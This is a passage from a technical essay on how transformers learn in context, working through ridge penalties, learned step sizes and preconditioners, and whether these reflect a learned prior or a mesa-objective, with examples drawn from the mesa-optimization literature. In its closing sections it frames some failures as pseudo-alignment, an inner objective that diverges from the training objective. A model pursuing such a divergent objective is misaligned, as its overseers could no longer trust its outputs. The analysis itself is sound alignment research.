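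Sun and colleagues first considered the fixed task of reconstructing a token from a corrupted copy. They then made the matrices $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ trainable, which they describe as letting the outer next-token training select a task from a family of reconstruction tasks. In a 125-million-parameter network, the inner steps lowered the reconstruction loss on test sequences, though not to zero.

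A low inner loss is not useful in itself in any of these layers. If training set all the values to zero, $\Phi=0$ would reduce the mesa-layer's loss to zero, but the layer would output only zeros. Only the next-token loss prevents this. Training favors inner problems whose solutions help predict text, even if the inner error stays high.

This complicates the earlier conclusion that MesaNet's loss fits the 2019 definition poorly because people chose it. They chose the squared error and the solver, but training determined what to fit. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise write that next-token training discovers the inner objectives but not the optimizers. Still, each of these objectives applies to one head in one layer, and later layers can use that head's output in any way that lowers the training loss. A difference between a head's loss and next-token error therefore doesn't show that the whole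 network optimizes for anything other than good predictions.

### Who chooses the error measure

Designers can also change the error measure without changing the training task. *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classifies sequence models by their inner loss and finds that almost all use either squared error or *dot-product similarity*, which rewards $\Phi k$ for pointing in the same direction as $v$. Among the paper's alternatives, Yaad uses the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a single outlier has less influence. Moneta uses a general power of the error. The paper reports that these designs have different strengths in language modeling, reasoning and recall, so a next-token training loss is compatible with more than one inner error measure.

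In their classification, linear attention without forgetting uses dot-product similarity, whereas the gradient-step account describes the same layer by a squared error. Both descriptions can be correct. Starting from $\Phi=0$, the two losses

$$\tfrac12\|v-\Phi k\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad -v^\top\Phi k$$

have the same gradient, $-vk^\top$, so one step on either gives the same result. They differ on the next step, because the gradient of the squared error shrinks as the fit improves while that of the dot product stays the same. Calling the objective of a single linear layer "least squares" is therefore partly a choice of description, unless the layer starts from nonzero in-context weights. The evidence from deeper models is more informative.

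A theorem by Mahankali and colleagues shows how strongly the architecture can restrict the error measure. They kept the single linear attention layer, the standard normal inputs and the squared training loss but made the targets nonlinear. Each prompt has its own function $f$, and its outputs are $f(x_i)$ plus normal noise. The function may be, for example, a random neural network of any depth or width with standard normal weights in its first and last layers. The best possible layer still predicts

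$$\hat y=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i^\top x_q ,$$

which is one gradient step from zero on a linear least-squares loss. Only the step size η may change.

The proof has three main steps:

1. The layer's prediction is linear in the query. As in the linear case, training therefore pulls the layer's effective weights toward a target, which is now the best linear predictor given the examples.
2. Each function is as likely as its negative. The terms in which the layer multiplies inputs by inputs or outputs by outputs therefore can't help on average, which leaves the products of an input and its own output.
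3. Each function is also as likely as any rotated version of it, so no direction is special and a single number η is all that remains to be tuned.

A straight line is generally a poor model of a random neural network, and the layer fits one only because it can't fit anything else. Mahankali and colleagues likewise suggest that the architecture keeps the layer from using the more complex structure in the outputs. Von Oswald and colleagues' full transformers didn't have this restriction, because their early layers could learn nonlinear features.

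The same proof has a consequence for noise. The theorem assumes normal noise, but the three steps only require noise that is independent of the inputs, symmetric around zero and not so wild that the averages are infinite. They therefore also cover Laplace noise, whose density falls off as $e^{-|\varepsilon|/b}$ and which produces large errors more often than normal noise of the same variance. If the targets are linear and the hidden vectors standard normal, the best step size works out to

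$$\eta=\frac{1}{n+d+1+\sigma^2},$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The shape of the noise doesn't matter. A layer trained with frequent outliers and one trained without them should make the same predictions, provided the variances are equal.

A larger network could do better. If the noise has some other density $p$ in place of the normal one, the earlier derivation of $J$ gives

$$J(w)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\,(y_i-w^\top x_i)-\log(\text{prior density of }w),$$

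and for Laplace noise the first sum becomes a sum of absolute errors. A network trained on squared error should still predict with the posterior mean, which no longer coincides exactly with the minimizer of $J$, but it should be similarly insensitive to outliers.

For example, suppose all inputs equal 1, the prior is very broad, and a prompt contains the outputs 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. After training on normal noise, the best prediction for another input of 1 is the average, 4. After training on Laplace noise with $b=1$, it is about 2.13. Both cases use the same prompt and the same formula for the training loss, so the difference comes entirely from the noise in the training data.

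In theory, then, the learned error measure depends on the training noise and not on the prompt, as long as the network is large enough and training gets close to the minimum. This is a prediction about optimal networks, not a measurement of trained ones. However, if some training prompts have normal noise and others Laplace noise, the best predictor uses the examples in the prompt to estimate which kind is present. An outlier like the 12 would then shift its prediction toward the Laplace answer. Even so, the prompt can only shift weight between kinds of noise that occurred in training, so a network trained on normal noise alone should still predict 4.

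## The regularizer and the prior over tasks

The error measure at least applies to outputs in the prompt, whereas the penalty λ‖w‖² involves no example. The penalty is therefore a more direct reply to the claim that whoever writes the prompt decides what the model fits. The writer supplies the examples, but the model reduces a sum that includes a term the writer did not choose and cannot remove, because training encoded it in the weights. The training loss does not contain this term either. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, notes that transformers come to perform ridge regression in the forward pass "without any explicit supervision to do so".

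### Four readings of one number

Suppose that each task hides a single number $w$ and that the prompt contains four noisy readings of it, $y_i=w+\text{noise}$. This is linear regression with every input equal to 1. If the hidden numbers and the noise both have variance 1, the best penalty is λ = σ²/τ² = 1, and the in-context objective is

$$J(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}(y_i-w)^2+w^2,\qquad \hat w=\frac{y_1+y_2+y_3+y_4}{5}=0.8\,\bar y ,$$

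where $\bar y$ is the mean of the readings. Take the readings 4, 5, 5 and 6. Plain least squares returns 5, where the squared errors add up to 2. Minimizing $J$ returns 4, where they add up to 6, because the penalty falls from 25 to 16 and more than makes up for the worse fit.

Accepting the worse fit pays off during training. The estimate misses $w$ by $0.8(\bar y-w)-0.2w$, so its expected squared error on a task with hidden number $w$ is

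$$0.64\cdot\tfrac14+0.04\,w^2=0.16+0.04\,w^2 .$$

Averaged over training tasks, where $w^2$ has mean 1, this is 0.20. Plain least squares has an error of 0.25 on every task. Noise in the query's own output adds 1 to both figures, so the training loss is 1.20 with the penalty and 1.25 without it. The base objective therefore favors an in-context objective that differs from the raw error on the prompt.

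Training can also find the penalty gradually, because every small increase in λ up to the best value, λ = 1, lowers the loss. For a general λ the average error is $(4+\lambda^2)/(4+\lambda)^2$, which falls from 0.25 at λ = 0 to 0.21 at λ = 0.5 and 0.20 at λ = 1, then rises to 0.22 at λ = 2.

The penalty helps only if the hidden number lies between −1.5 and 1.5, as it does in about 87% of training tasks. For a task with $w=5$, the expected error is 1.16 with the penalty and 0.25 with least squares. Fewer than one training task in a million has a hidden number that far from zero, so these failures have almost no effect on the training loss. Given many such tasks after training, the model will keep minimizing $J$ and predicting badly.

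As the earlier derivation showed, the people who chose the training data determined λ through the distribution of tasks, which the prompt doesn't reveal. The claim that the model takes its whole target from the prompt is therefore false even in the simplest noisy case.

Changing the training target can remove the penalty. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses prompts that each contain 50 noisy points from a line with a random intercept and slope, and trains the model to reproduce the least-squares prediction instead of an actual output. With noise of variance 0.04 and coefficients of variance 1, training on actual outputs would favor λ = 0.04. Training on least-squares predictions favors λ = 0, because a model that copies least squares exactly has zero error. In the example with four readings, the same change would move the best multiplier from 0.8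 to 1.

That experiment also penalizes large output weights in the transformer. This penalty is part of the training loss and acts on θ. It is easy to confuse with λ‖w‖², which acts on the in-context weights and arises even without a penalty on θ.

### Penalties in trained models

A regression transformer outputs only predictions, but researchers can recover the linear weights implied by its predictions. They keep the examples fixed, collect predictions for many queries and solve for the linear function that produces them. Akyürek and colleagues introduced this method in the paper where they also found that the best-fitting ridge penalty follows σ²/τ².

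Ridge regression is only one possible outcome. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) kept the functions linear and changed only the distribution of the hidden vectors. The outputs had no noise, so the penalty affected only the choice among weight vectors that fit the examples exactly.

A case with two coordinates and one example shows how much a tiebreaker can matter. If the input (1, 2) has the output 3, any weights with $w_1+2w_2=3$ fit perfectly. Different training distributions favor different choices among them:

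| Hidden vectors in training | Quantity to minimize among exact fits | Weights chosen | Prediction for the query (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal variances | $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.6 |
| Normal, variances 1 and ¼ | $w_1^2+4w_2^2$ | (1.5, 0.75) | 1.5 |
| Mostly zeros | Sum of the absolute weights | (0, 1.5) | 0 |
| Every coordinate 1 or −1 | Largest absolute weight | (1, 1) | 1 |

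All four rows have the same prompt, the same formula for the training loss, and zero error on the example.

Panwar and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on 20-dimensional versions of these tasks, with up to 40 examples per prompt. The second row gives the cleanest test, because minimizing its quantity gives the exact posterior mean. On that task, the weights recovered from the transformer nearly matched the minimizer at every prompt length. When the hidden vectors consisted of ones and minus ones, the recovered weights began to look like ones and minus ones after about ten examples. For that task and one with low-rank matrices, the researchers also approximated the posterior mean by random sampling on smaller problems, and the transformer's errors closely matched those of the approximation.

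Panwar and colleagues found the same dependence on training data with curves made of sine and cosine waves. When every training function could contain all ten frequencies, the models' predictions favored none of them. When the training functions had different maximum frequencies, low frequencies appeared in more functions than high ones did, and predictions from prompts with few examples favored low frequencies. Training data weighted toward high frequencies reversed this bias. They conclude that transformers emulate the Bayesian predictor and add no bias of their own.

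The evidence on sparse tasks doesn't support a conclusion that strong. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* used 20-dimensional hidden vectors with all but three randomly chosen coordinates set to zero. It compared the trained transformer with Lasso, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and so tends to set many weights to exactly zero. The transformer had clearly learned to exploit the zeros. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, its error was 0.58 after five examples and 0.09 after ten, close to Lasso's 0.62 and 0.08. The shortest vector that fits the examples, which is what least squares returns here, would have expected errors of 0.75 and 0.50.

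But an ideal Bayesian predictor would do far better than either. There are only 1,140 ways to choose three nonzero coordinates out of 20, and because the outputs are noise-free, only the right combination fits four examples exactly. A predictor that tried every combination would have no error from the fourth example on. The transformer still had more than half of the maximum error after five examples. It behaved much more like Lasso, a practical method that doesn't search through combinations, than like the posterior mean, which minimizes the expected training loss.

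The unnecessary ridge penalty that Akyürek and colleagues found in smaller models is further evidence that penalties in trained models reflect both the training tasks and what the network can compute. Panwar and colleagues allow for the effect of capacity when they suggest that small transformers appear to run gradient descent because it is the best approximation to Bayesian inference they can compute.

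### Whether the penalty adapts to the prompt

A model can store one fixed value of λ or estimate a suitable value from each prompt. Akyürek and colleagues do not specify in their main text whether they used one model for all combinations of variances or a separate model for each, so their result fits either a stored or an estimated λ.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* reports a more informative experiment. The researchers trained a model on noise-free prompts, for which the best penalty is zero, then tested it on examples with added noise of variance 1. Since the hidden vectors also had variance 1 per coordinate, the best predictor was now ridge regression with λ = 1. The model's error instead followed that of unpenalized least squares, except when the number of examples was close to the number of coordinates, 20. Even near 20, the model's error had a bump like the one in least-squares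 error, which occurs because there are just enough weights to fit all the noise. The model had kept the zero penalty that suited its training data. The researchers remark that one couldn't expect it to have learned anything else.

A stored penalty can add a lot of error when the noise changes. In the example with four readings, if the noise variance rises from 1 to 16, the best multiplier falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and gives an average error of 0.8. A model that still multiplies by 0.8 has an average error of 2.6, which is worse than ignoring the prompt and always answering zero.

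The same researchers also rescaled the tasks by multiplying the hidden vectors by factors between 1/3 and 3. After 40 examples, the model's error stayed below 0.03. This is weak evidence that the model can estimate the scale, because 40 noise-free examples completely determine a 20-dimensional vector without any prior.

Training on varied tasks should produce a penalty that adapts to the readings. Suppose half of the training tasks in the four-reading example have hidden numbers with standard deviation 1 and the other half have hidden numbers with standard deviation 5. The readings 4, 5, 5 and 6 are then about 3,000 times as probable under the wider distribution, and the best estimate is 4.95 instead of 4. If the readings average 1, they are about three times as probable under the narrower distribution, and the best estimate is about 0.85, so no single value of λ gives both estimates.

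Panwar and colleagues tested a mixture of this kind, using ten-dimensional tasks from two equally common groups. The first coordinate of the hidden vector was 3 in one group and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine coordinates were standard normal in both. As in the earlier mixture, the best predictor blends the answers for the two groups. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched this predictor's, and the weights recovered from the transformer were nearly identical to the predictor's at every prompt length.

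The groups differed in the center of the prior, not in its width or the amount of noise, so the experiment shows only that a transformer can weigh two priors against each other. Estimating λ would require the same kind of calculation. The paper also shows the limits of this flexibility. One model was trained on vectors of ones and minus ones, and another on vectors in which a sequence of ten numbers, each −2, −1, 1 or 2, appeared twice. The second model did better on prompts with the repeated vectors, as expected. The first did better on prompts with ordinary normal vectors, which neither had trained on. Both models received the same examples in those prompts, so the difference came from what each had learned in training.

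*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this as a practical shortcoming. Learning from many tasks fixes the balance between the prior and the examples, and users have no direct way to change it. The paper argues that in-context learning needs an additional control over it. Users can change the balance only indirectly, for example by pasting the four readings into the prompt four times. This gives $J$ sixteen data terms against one penalty and moves its minimizer from 4 to about 4.7, but it misrepresents the evidence by counting each reading as four independent ones.

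### A belief or a goal

Defenders of the original argument can accept all of this and still deny that the penalty is part of a goal. A statistician who wants only an accurate estimate, and knows that most hidden numbers are close to zero, would also multiply the mean by 0.8. On this view, the model's goal is accuracy, and the penalty reflects its prior over tasks.

Hubinger and colleagues allow for this reading. They distinguish two ways in which a mesa-optimizer can come to contain the base objective. In *internalization*, training adjusts the mesa-objective until it agrees with the base objective. In *modeling*, the system represents the base objective as a fact about the world, while its own objective may remain different. The system would usually get information about the base objective from its inputs, but they note in a footnote that training can also supply it without making it part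 of the mesa-objective. Their example is a prior on tasks, "having no direct bearing on the mesa-objective".

The regression penalty fits this description well. Hubinger and colleagues also predict that a local training process will pick up such information in small pieces, because each piece improves the system's prior over its tasks and therefore its score. In the four-reading example, each small increase in λ from 0 to 1 lowers the average error.

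However, the footnote assumes a system in which one can tell the prior from the objective. In the example, the sum that the model minimizes is

$$J(w)=(4-w)^2+(5-w)^2+(5-w)^2+(6-w)^2+(0-w)^2 .$$

The last term is the penalty, written as a fifth reading of zero. It has the same form and weight as the other terms and contributes to the gradient in the same way. The only visible difference is that the four readings come from the prompt and the zero comes from the trained weights. According to the footnote, this doesn't determine whether the penalty is part of the prior or the objective, since something that training put into the weights may belong to either.

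The other four terms are no better candidates for a goal. Their form, equally weighted squares, reflects the noise in training, so it is also an expectation about the data. If the penalty is a belief for this reason, the data terms are beliefs too, and $J$ as a whole only measures how improbable each candidate is. The goal would then have to be something outside $J$, such as the smallest expected error in the estimate:

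$$\min_{\hat w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w-w)^2\mid y_1,\dots,y_4\big].$$

This is the base objective applied to a single prompt, apart from the noise in the query. So one can treat all of $J$ as the criterion by which the model selects an estimate, which makes the learned penalty part of the mesa-objective. One can also treat all of $J$ as a means of finding the most accurate estimate, but then the in-context least-squares loss was never the mesa-objective. It is hard to justify treating the fit to the examples as the goal and only the penalty as a belief.

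Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective as whatever criterion the system uses to select among its candidates, which slightly favors counting the whole of $J$. But their definition is about selecting outputs, and the candidates here are guesses about a hidden number. Choosing the most probable guess is a typical step in inference, whatever goal the result later serves.

Predictions on similar prompts can't show which of the two interpretations is correct. Suppose one estimator uses the training prior as its belief about $w$ and minimizes only expected squared error. A second has a flat prior over $w$, but its objective also includes a preference for small estimates, in the form of a penalty of $\hat w^2/4$. Under the flat prior, expected squared error is $(\hat w-\bar y)^2$ plus a constant, so adding the penalty moves the best answer to $\bar y/1.25=0.8\,\bar y$. The first estimator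 gives the same answer on every prompt with four readings, so both return 4 when the readings average 5.

The two estimators respond differently to the number of readings. With $n$ readings, the estimator with the prior multiplies the mean by $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for one reading, about 0.94 for 16 and 0.99 for 100. The estimator with the cost multiplies it by 0.8 for any $n$. The prior's influence therefore shrinks toward zero as readings accumulate, while the influence of the preference expressed by the cost stays the same. A network that adds a fixed penalty to the sum of the squared errors behaves like the first estimator, and one that adds it to their average behaves like the second.

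By this test, the ridge solutions that trained models match look like belief, since ridge regression adds a fixed penalty, λ‖w‖², to a sum of squared errors that grows with each example. This is limited evidence, because models that predict after every example have to do well at many prompt lengths, so the training loss penalizes a constant pull toward zero, whatever its source. The test is more informative on prompts longer than those in training, but there a crude computation can look like a preference. The single linear attention layer that Wu and colleagues analyzed shrinks its estimates even on very long prompts, but this results from a matrix tuned to shorter prompts rather than a preference for small weights. Panwar and colleagues likewise found that position encodings, which mark each token's place in the prompt, badly hurt performance on long prompts, and that removing them helped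 considerably.

Another test would be to use the same network for a different purpose, since a prior is useful for many questions about $w$. With the readings 4, 5, 5 and 6, the posterior is normal with mean 4 and variance 0.2. If the scoring rule penalizes underestimates three times as much as overestimates, per unit of error, the best answer is about 4.3. Researchers could freeze a trained transformer and train only a new output layer to give such answers. If the layer could recover the whole posterior from the existing activations, the network would represent what $w$ is likely to be in a way that doesn't depend on one scoring rule. This would support the belief reading much better than a match with ridge regression does. If the layer could recover only the number 4, the result wouldn't settle the question, because a network trained to output a mean doesn't have to store anything else.

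Methods that extract a model's prior from its predictions don't replace this test. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) generates continuations from a trained transformer's own predictions to obtain the prior they imply. This can show which prior would account for the predictions, but the method treats the predictions as beliefs from the start.

The adaptive models give the best evidence so far that a learned prior can work as a belief. In Panwar and colleagues' mixture, examples that fit one group better reduce the influence of the other group's prior, as they should if the network is estimating which kind of task it faces. A model with a single stored λ gives no such evidence, because it keeps shrinking its estimates however many large hidden weights it is tested on. We would expect this from a fixed preference for small weights, but also from a statistician who is completely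 certain of the wrong prior.

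## Step size, preconditioning and unfinished optimization

A penalty moves the minimum of the in-context objective, but a transformer with a single linear attention layer generally doesn't reach the minimum because it takes only one gradient step. The result of that step depends on the prompt's examples. It can also depend on the starting weights, the step size and the preconditioner that rescales the gradient, none of which are in the prompt.

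Training determines all three. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction for sequence prediction, the step size η and the starting matrix Φ₀ are entries of the layer's weight matrices. In their regression experiments, the learned starting weights were close to zero when training began from small attention weights. The learned step size was the one that minimized the average loss across tasks for the number of steps available.

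### How training sets the step

In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett derive the learned step exactly. Each of their training prompts has N noise-free examples. The hidden vectors are standard normal, and the inputs are normal with covariance matrix Λ, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariances between coordinates. Zhang and colleagues prove that training from a suitable starting point reaches a global minimum of the training loss, although that loss is not convex. Given a new prompt with M examples, the trained layer predicts with the in-context weights

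$$\hat w=\Gamma^{-1}\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i x_i,\qquad \Gamma=\Lambda+\frac1N\big(\Lambda+\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\,I\big),$$

where tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances. This is one gradient step from zero on the average squared error over the prompt, with Γ⁻¹ as the preconditioner. Λ and N describe the training prompts, so Γ stays the same whatever prompt the layer receives.

For example, suppose the inputs have two independent coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and N = 100. Γ is then diagonal, with entries 4.09 and 1.06. If a new prompt has the hidden vector (3, 3) and very many examples, the average of $y_ix_i$ approaches (12, 3), because each hidden weight is multiplied by the variance of its coordinate. A plain gradient step multiplies both numbers by the same η, and no η turns (12, 3) into (3, 3). Dividing them by 4.09 and 1.06 instead gives (2.93, 2.83), which is close to the hidden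 vector.

As with the layer that Wu and colleagues analyzed, more examples in the new prompt won't close the remaining gap, which comes from the length of the training prompts. To see why, take a single coordinate with variance 1 and let $m$ be the average of $x_i^2$ in a training prompt. The average of $y_ix_i$ is then $m$ times the hidden weight. Least squares divides by $m$ and recovers the hidden weight exactly. The layer can't divide by a number that changes from prompt to prompt, so it multiplies by a fixed number $a$, and training picks the $a$ that minimizes $\mathbb{E}(1-am)^2$. The solution is

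$$a=\frac{\mathbb{E}[m]}{\mathbb{E}[m^2]}=\frac{1}{1+2/N},$$

which is 0.83 for ten training examples and 0.98 for a hundred. In short prompts $m$ fluctuates a lot, and a smaller step limits the damage when it happens to be large.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues independently found the same solution in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. They describe the trace term in Γ as a regularizer that matters most when prompts are short and inputs have high variance. The layer shrinks its estimate only because it can't invert each prompt's input covariance, whereas the penalty in ridge regression reflects a prior over tasks. The outputs have no noise, so once a prompt has as many examples as the inputs have coordinates, the best predictor uses no penalty.

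### Inputs with twice the variance

Now double the variance of both coordinates in the new prompt and keep everything else the same. The average of $y_ix_i$ doubles to (24, 6), but the layer still divides by 4.09 and 1.06. For very long prompts, the results are:

| Variance relative to training | In-context weights (true: 3, 3) | Expected squared error | Error from always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|
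| Same | (2.93, 2.83) | 0.05 | 45 |
| Double | (5.87, 5.66) | 80 | 90 |
| Triple | (8.80, 8.49) | 494 | 135 |

At double the variance, the loss over the prompt is twice as steep, so the step is about twice as long as it should be and ends on the other side of the minimum, almost as far away as it started. At triple the variance, the layer does much worse than it would by ignoring the examples. Least squares would recover (3, 3) in all three cases.

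On long noise-free prompts like these, the average squared error on the examples equals the expected error on the query, so the layer again fails at both, like the agent that blunders around the maze.

Zhang and colleagues show that the layer tolerates several other changes, as long as both the training prompts and the new prompt are long. The hidden vector can have any size and come from any distribution. The outputs can be noisy or even depend nonlinearly on the inputs, in which case the layer comes close to the best linear predictor. The query can also come from a different distribution than the examples. None of these changes affects the covariance of the example inputs, the only property of the data that the layer has stored in Γ.

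### Failures on the training distribution

One might expect training on varied inputs to solve the problem, but for a single linear layer it doesn't. Consider one coordinate and very long prompts, and let $v$ be the variance of the inputs in a particular prompt. With step size $a$, the layer estimates $av$ times the hidden weight, so its expected squared error is proportional to $v(1-av)^2$. Averaged over prompts, this error is smallest at

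$$a=\frac{\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{\mathbb{E}[v^3]} .$$

If every prompt has the same variance, $a$ equals $1/v$ and the step reaches the minimum. Zhang and colleagues instead drew the variances from an exponential distribution with mean 1, for which $a$ = 2/6 = 1/3. The layer's estimates are then on average one third of the true weight, and they are correct only for prompts whose variance is 3. High-variance prompts have the most influence on $a$ because overshooting on them produces such large errors. Even with unlimited examples, the layer's error is one third of the error from always predicting zero.

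The same calculation explains a result from Zheng and colleagues, whose single layer learns to take one gradient step from zero. In their sequences, the hidden matrix rotates every coordinate in the complex plane, so each coordinate keeps the size it had in the first vector. Its squared size is $v$ here. If the first vector is standard normal, $v^2$ and $v^3$ average 3 and 15, so after training on long sequences the step size is 1/5. The prediction for a coordinate of size 1 is then 1/5 as large as it should be, and for one of size 3 it is 9/5 as large. On average the predictions are a fifth of the true next vector, and longer sequences don't correct this.

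Zheng and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for the layer to recover the true rule from long sequences. In effect, one step size must suit every possible first vector. This holds, for example, if the first vector always has exactly one nonzero coordinate, of fixed size $c$, because the step size $1/c^2$ is then right for all sequences. Most familiar distributions, including the normal, don't satisfy the condition. Simulations with five coordinates and sequences of 100 vectors confirmed both the success with sparse first vectors and the factor of 1/5 with normal ones.

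The training loss penalizes the wrong step size on almost every prompt, but the layer keeps making the error because no setting of its weights avoids it. This differs from the maze agent's preference for red objects, which there was no opportunity to correct during training.

### More layers and softmax attention

Von Oswald and colleagues prove that a linear transformer with suitable weights and enough layers can get arbitrarily close to the minimum of a regularized in-context loss.

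In deeper models, training also determines how the steps change from layer to layer. Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer linear transformers on inputs with five coordinates of unequal variance. The learned preconditioners matched the inverse of the input covariance, apart from an overall scale, and stayed far from the plain gradient step. When the layers could also transform the inputs, the early steps were short and the later ones longer. Ahn and colleagues think the early layers even out the steepness of the loss, which makes longer steps safe. Their theorem for several layers shows that the gradient of the training loss is almost zero at some parameter settings of this kind, but not that these settings are the best solutions. In the experiments, the loss came close to zero.

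Full transformers tolerate changes in the inputs better than a single linear layer. Zhang and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on inputs with 20 coordinates, then tested them on prompts whose input variances were drawn at random for each prompt. A model trained with all variances equal to 1 did well when the test variances averaged 1, but failed when they averaged 4 or 9. Training on random variances improved the results for large variances, but the models still didn't match least squares when the variances averaged 9.

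With softmax attention, the step size can depend on the prompt, as in the kernel gradient step that Dragutinović and colleagues found. Their model is given 100 labeled points on a sphere and has to assign another point, the query, to one of five classes. Training sets the kernel's width, which controls how quickly similarity falls off with distance, and an overall scale for the step. The layer then divides this scale by the total similarity between the query and the examples, so the step is smaller when many examples lie near the query.

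Most trained softmax layers closely matched such a step. Dragutinović and colleagues removed the learned kernel width and the adaptive step size one at a time. Without a learned width, the adaptive step size helped little. With a good width but a fixed step size, accuracy was almost as high, but the loss was worse because the predictions were less confident. Some models trained on the same task instead learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their labels. Every input has length 1, so the experiments don't test the kind of rescaling that makes linear attention fail.

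The division does prevent overshooting caused by adding more examples. In the earlier example with noisy readings, where every input equals 1, softmax attention weights all readings equally and returns a fixed multiple of their mean, however many there are. A linear layer that sums over the readings without dividing by their number takes a longer step with each additional reading.

### One step, two objectives

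So far, the single step has appeared as an incomplete minimization of squared error over the prompt. The same step is also the complete minimization of a different function. Starting from zero, one plain step on the summed squared error gives

$$w=\eta X^\top y .$$

Now consider

$$K(w)=\frac{1}{2\eta}\|w\|^2-w^\top X^\top y .$$

The gradient of $K$ is $w/\eta-X^\top y$, which is zero only at $w=\eta X^\top y$. The first term of $K$ penalizes large weights and curves upward in every direction, so this point is the unique minimum. The second term is the dot-product similarity described earlier. A layer that computes $\eta X^\top y$ can therefore be described as a crude optimizer of the squared error or a perfect optimizer of $K$.

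To compare $K$ with ridge regression, we can expand the ridge loss and drop the part that doesn't depend on $w$:

$$\tfrac12 w^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)\,w-w^\top X^\top y .$$

The two functions have the same linear term, which comes from the prompt. They differ in the quadratic term, where ridge regression uses the inputs in the prompt and $K$ uses only the stored step size. If all $n$ inputs equal 1, the functions coincide when $n+\lambda=1/\eta$. With η = 0.2, this happens for four readings and λ = 1, where both methods return 0.8 times the mean. For other numbers of readings they disagree:

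| Readings | One step with η = 0.2 | Ridge with λ = 1 | λ at which ridge would match the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 × mean | 0.5 × mean | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 × mean | 0.8 × mean | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 × mean | 0.9 × mean | −4 |
| 11 | 2.2 × mean | 0.92 × mean | −6 |

If nine readings average 5, ridge regression returns 4.5 and the single step returns 9. With eleven readings, the step raises the squared error on the prompt above its value at zero. If squared error is the layer's objective, then the layer's only step works against that objective in this case, whereas $K$ is at its minimum in every row.

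Zhang and colleagues' layer fits the same pattern. Its in-context weights minimize

$$\tfrac12 w^\top\Gamma\, w-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i\,w^\top x_i .$$

The average squared error over the prompt has the same linear term, but its quadratic term contains the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ in place of Γ. So the layer combines the slope of the prompt's loss with a curvature learned from the training prompts. When the variance of the inputs doubles, the curvature of the prompt's loss doubles, but the learned curvature stays the same.

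A third description treats the step as exact inference. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) analyzes a method that trains starting weights from which a model can adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps. The paper notes that, for linear models, stopping gradient descent early is exactly equivalent to placing a Gaussian prior on the weights, centered at the starting weights. Each intermediate point of the descent is then the most probable set of weights under an implicit posterior. In the example with four readings, one step from $w_0$ gives $0.2\,w_0+0.8\,\bar y$, so starting at 10 with readings that average 5 leads to 6. A statistician who knew that the hidden numbers had mean 10 and variance 1, and that the noise had variance 1, would also estimate 6.

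However, this equivalence is limited. In the last column of the table, the implied penalty is 4 for one reading, 1 for four and −4 for nine. A prior belief about the hidden number shouldn't depend on how many readings are available, and a negative penalty doesn't correspond to any Gaussian prior. For a fixed set of inputs and a short enough step, we can always find a prior that explains the result, but the layer doesn't store that prior and apply it to other prompts.

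### Incapacity or a learned objective

The choice of description affects what a failure means for inner alignment. If the objective is the squared error over the prompt, the layer that returns 9 instead of 4.5 is a poor optimizer with a harmless objective. If the objective is $K$, the layer optimizes perfectly, but the objective leads to bad predictions on new prompts, which is pseudo-alignment. We can't tell from the layer's predictions which description is right, even on unusual prompts, because both describe the same function from prompts to predictions.

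We should be suspicious of $K$ because any program that outputs a number $f$ perfectly minimizes $(z-f)^2$ over $z$, so we can always find an objective that a computation appears to optimize perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes such cases by requiring a search and an explicitly represented objective. But one gradient step doesn't compare candidates either, so the definition gives the squared error little advantage in a single layer. A better reason to prefer one description would be that it still holds when we change the computation.

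Von Oswald and colleagues made one such change by applying a trained layer several times, although it had run only once during training. Each application updates the outputs stored in the tokens, so the next one works on the remaining errors. With four readings that average 5 and η = 0.2, the layer would return 4, then 4.8, then 4.96. These values approach the least-squares answer of 5, while the minimum of $K$ stays at 4. A single squared-error loss accounts for the whole sequence, but describing each step as a perfect minimization would require a new function for every step.

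The repeated layer's loss fell exactly as it did for repeated gradient descent, once the researchers had damped both with a factor of 0.75. A step size chosen for a single step can be too large for repeated ones, so the need for damping isn't surprising. The match is moderately good evidence for the squared-error description. Its main weakness is that the researchers added the repetition, so it shows what the learned step can be used for, not what the one-layer model does by itself.

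If a failure persists after retraining that penalizes it, a lack of capability is the more natural explanation. The single linear layer still fails when trained on random variances. The GPT-2 models improved when their training data included varied inputs, so some of their earlier failures did depend on what they had learned. That doesn't establish a learned objective, since training on varied inputs can also improve an optimizer. The trend with depth also suggests a lack of capability, because Akyürek and colleagues' larger models came closer to least squares on noise-free prompts than their smaller ones did.

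Evidence for a learned objective would have to come from a network that could perform better but doesn't. For example, researchers could give a deep transformer inputs with twice the training variance and probe whether its activations encode the new variance. They could then edit that part of the activations and check whether the predictions change accordingly. If the network represented the new variance accurately and used it for other calculations, but still scaled its step to the training variance, it would resemble an agent that sees the door but walks to the red object. A single linear attention layer can't provide this evidence because it never computes the curvature of the prompt's loss.

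Prompts with more examples than in training are a poor substitute for such a test because of the position-encoding problem mentioned earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that the error of their GPT-2 models jumped as soon as prompts exceeded the training length, and they suspect the same cause.

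## Training on a limited number of tasks

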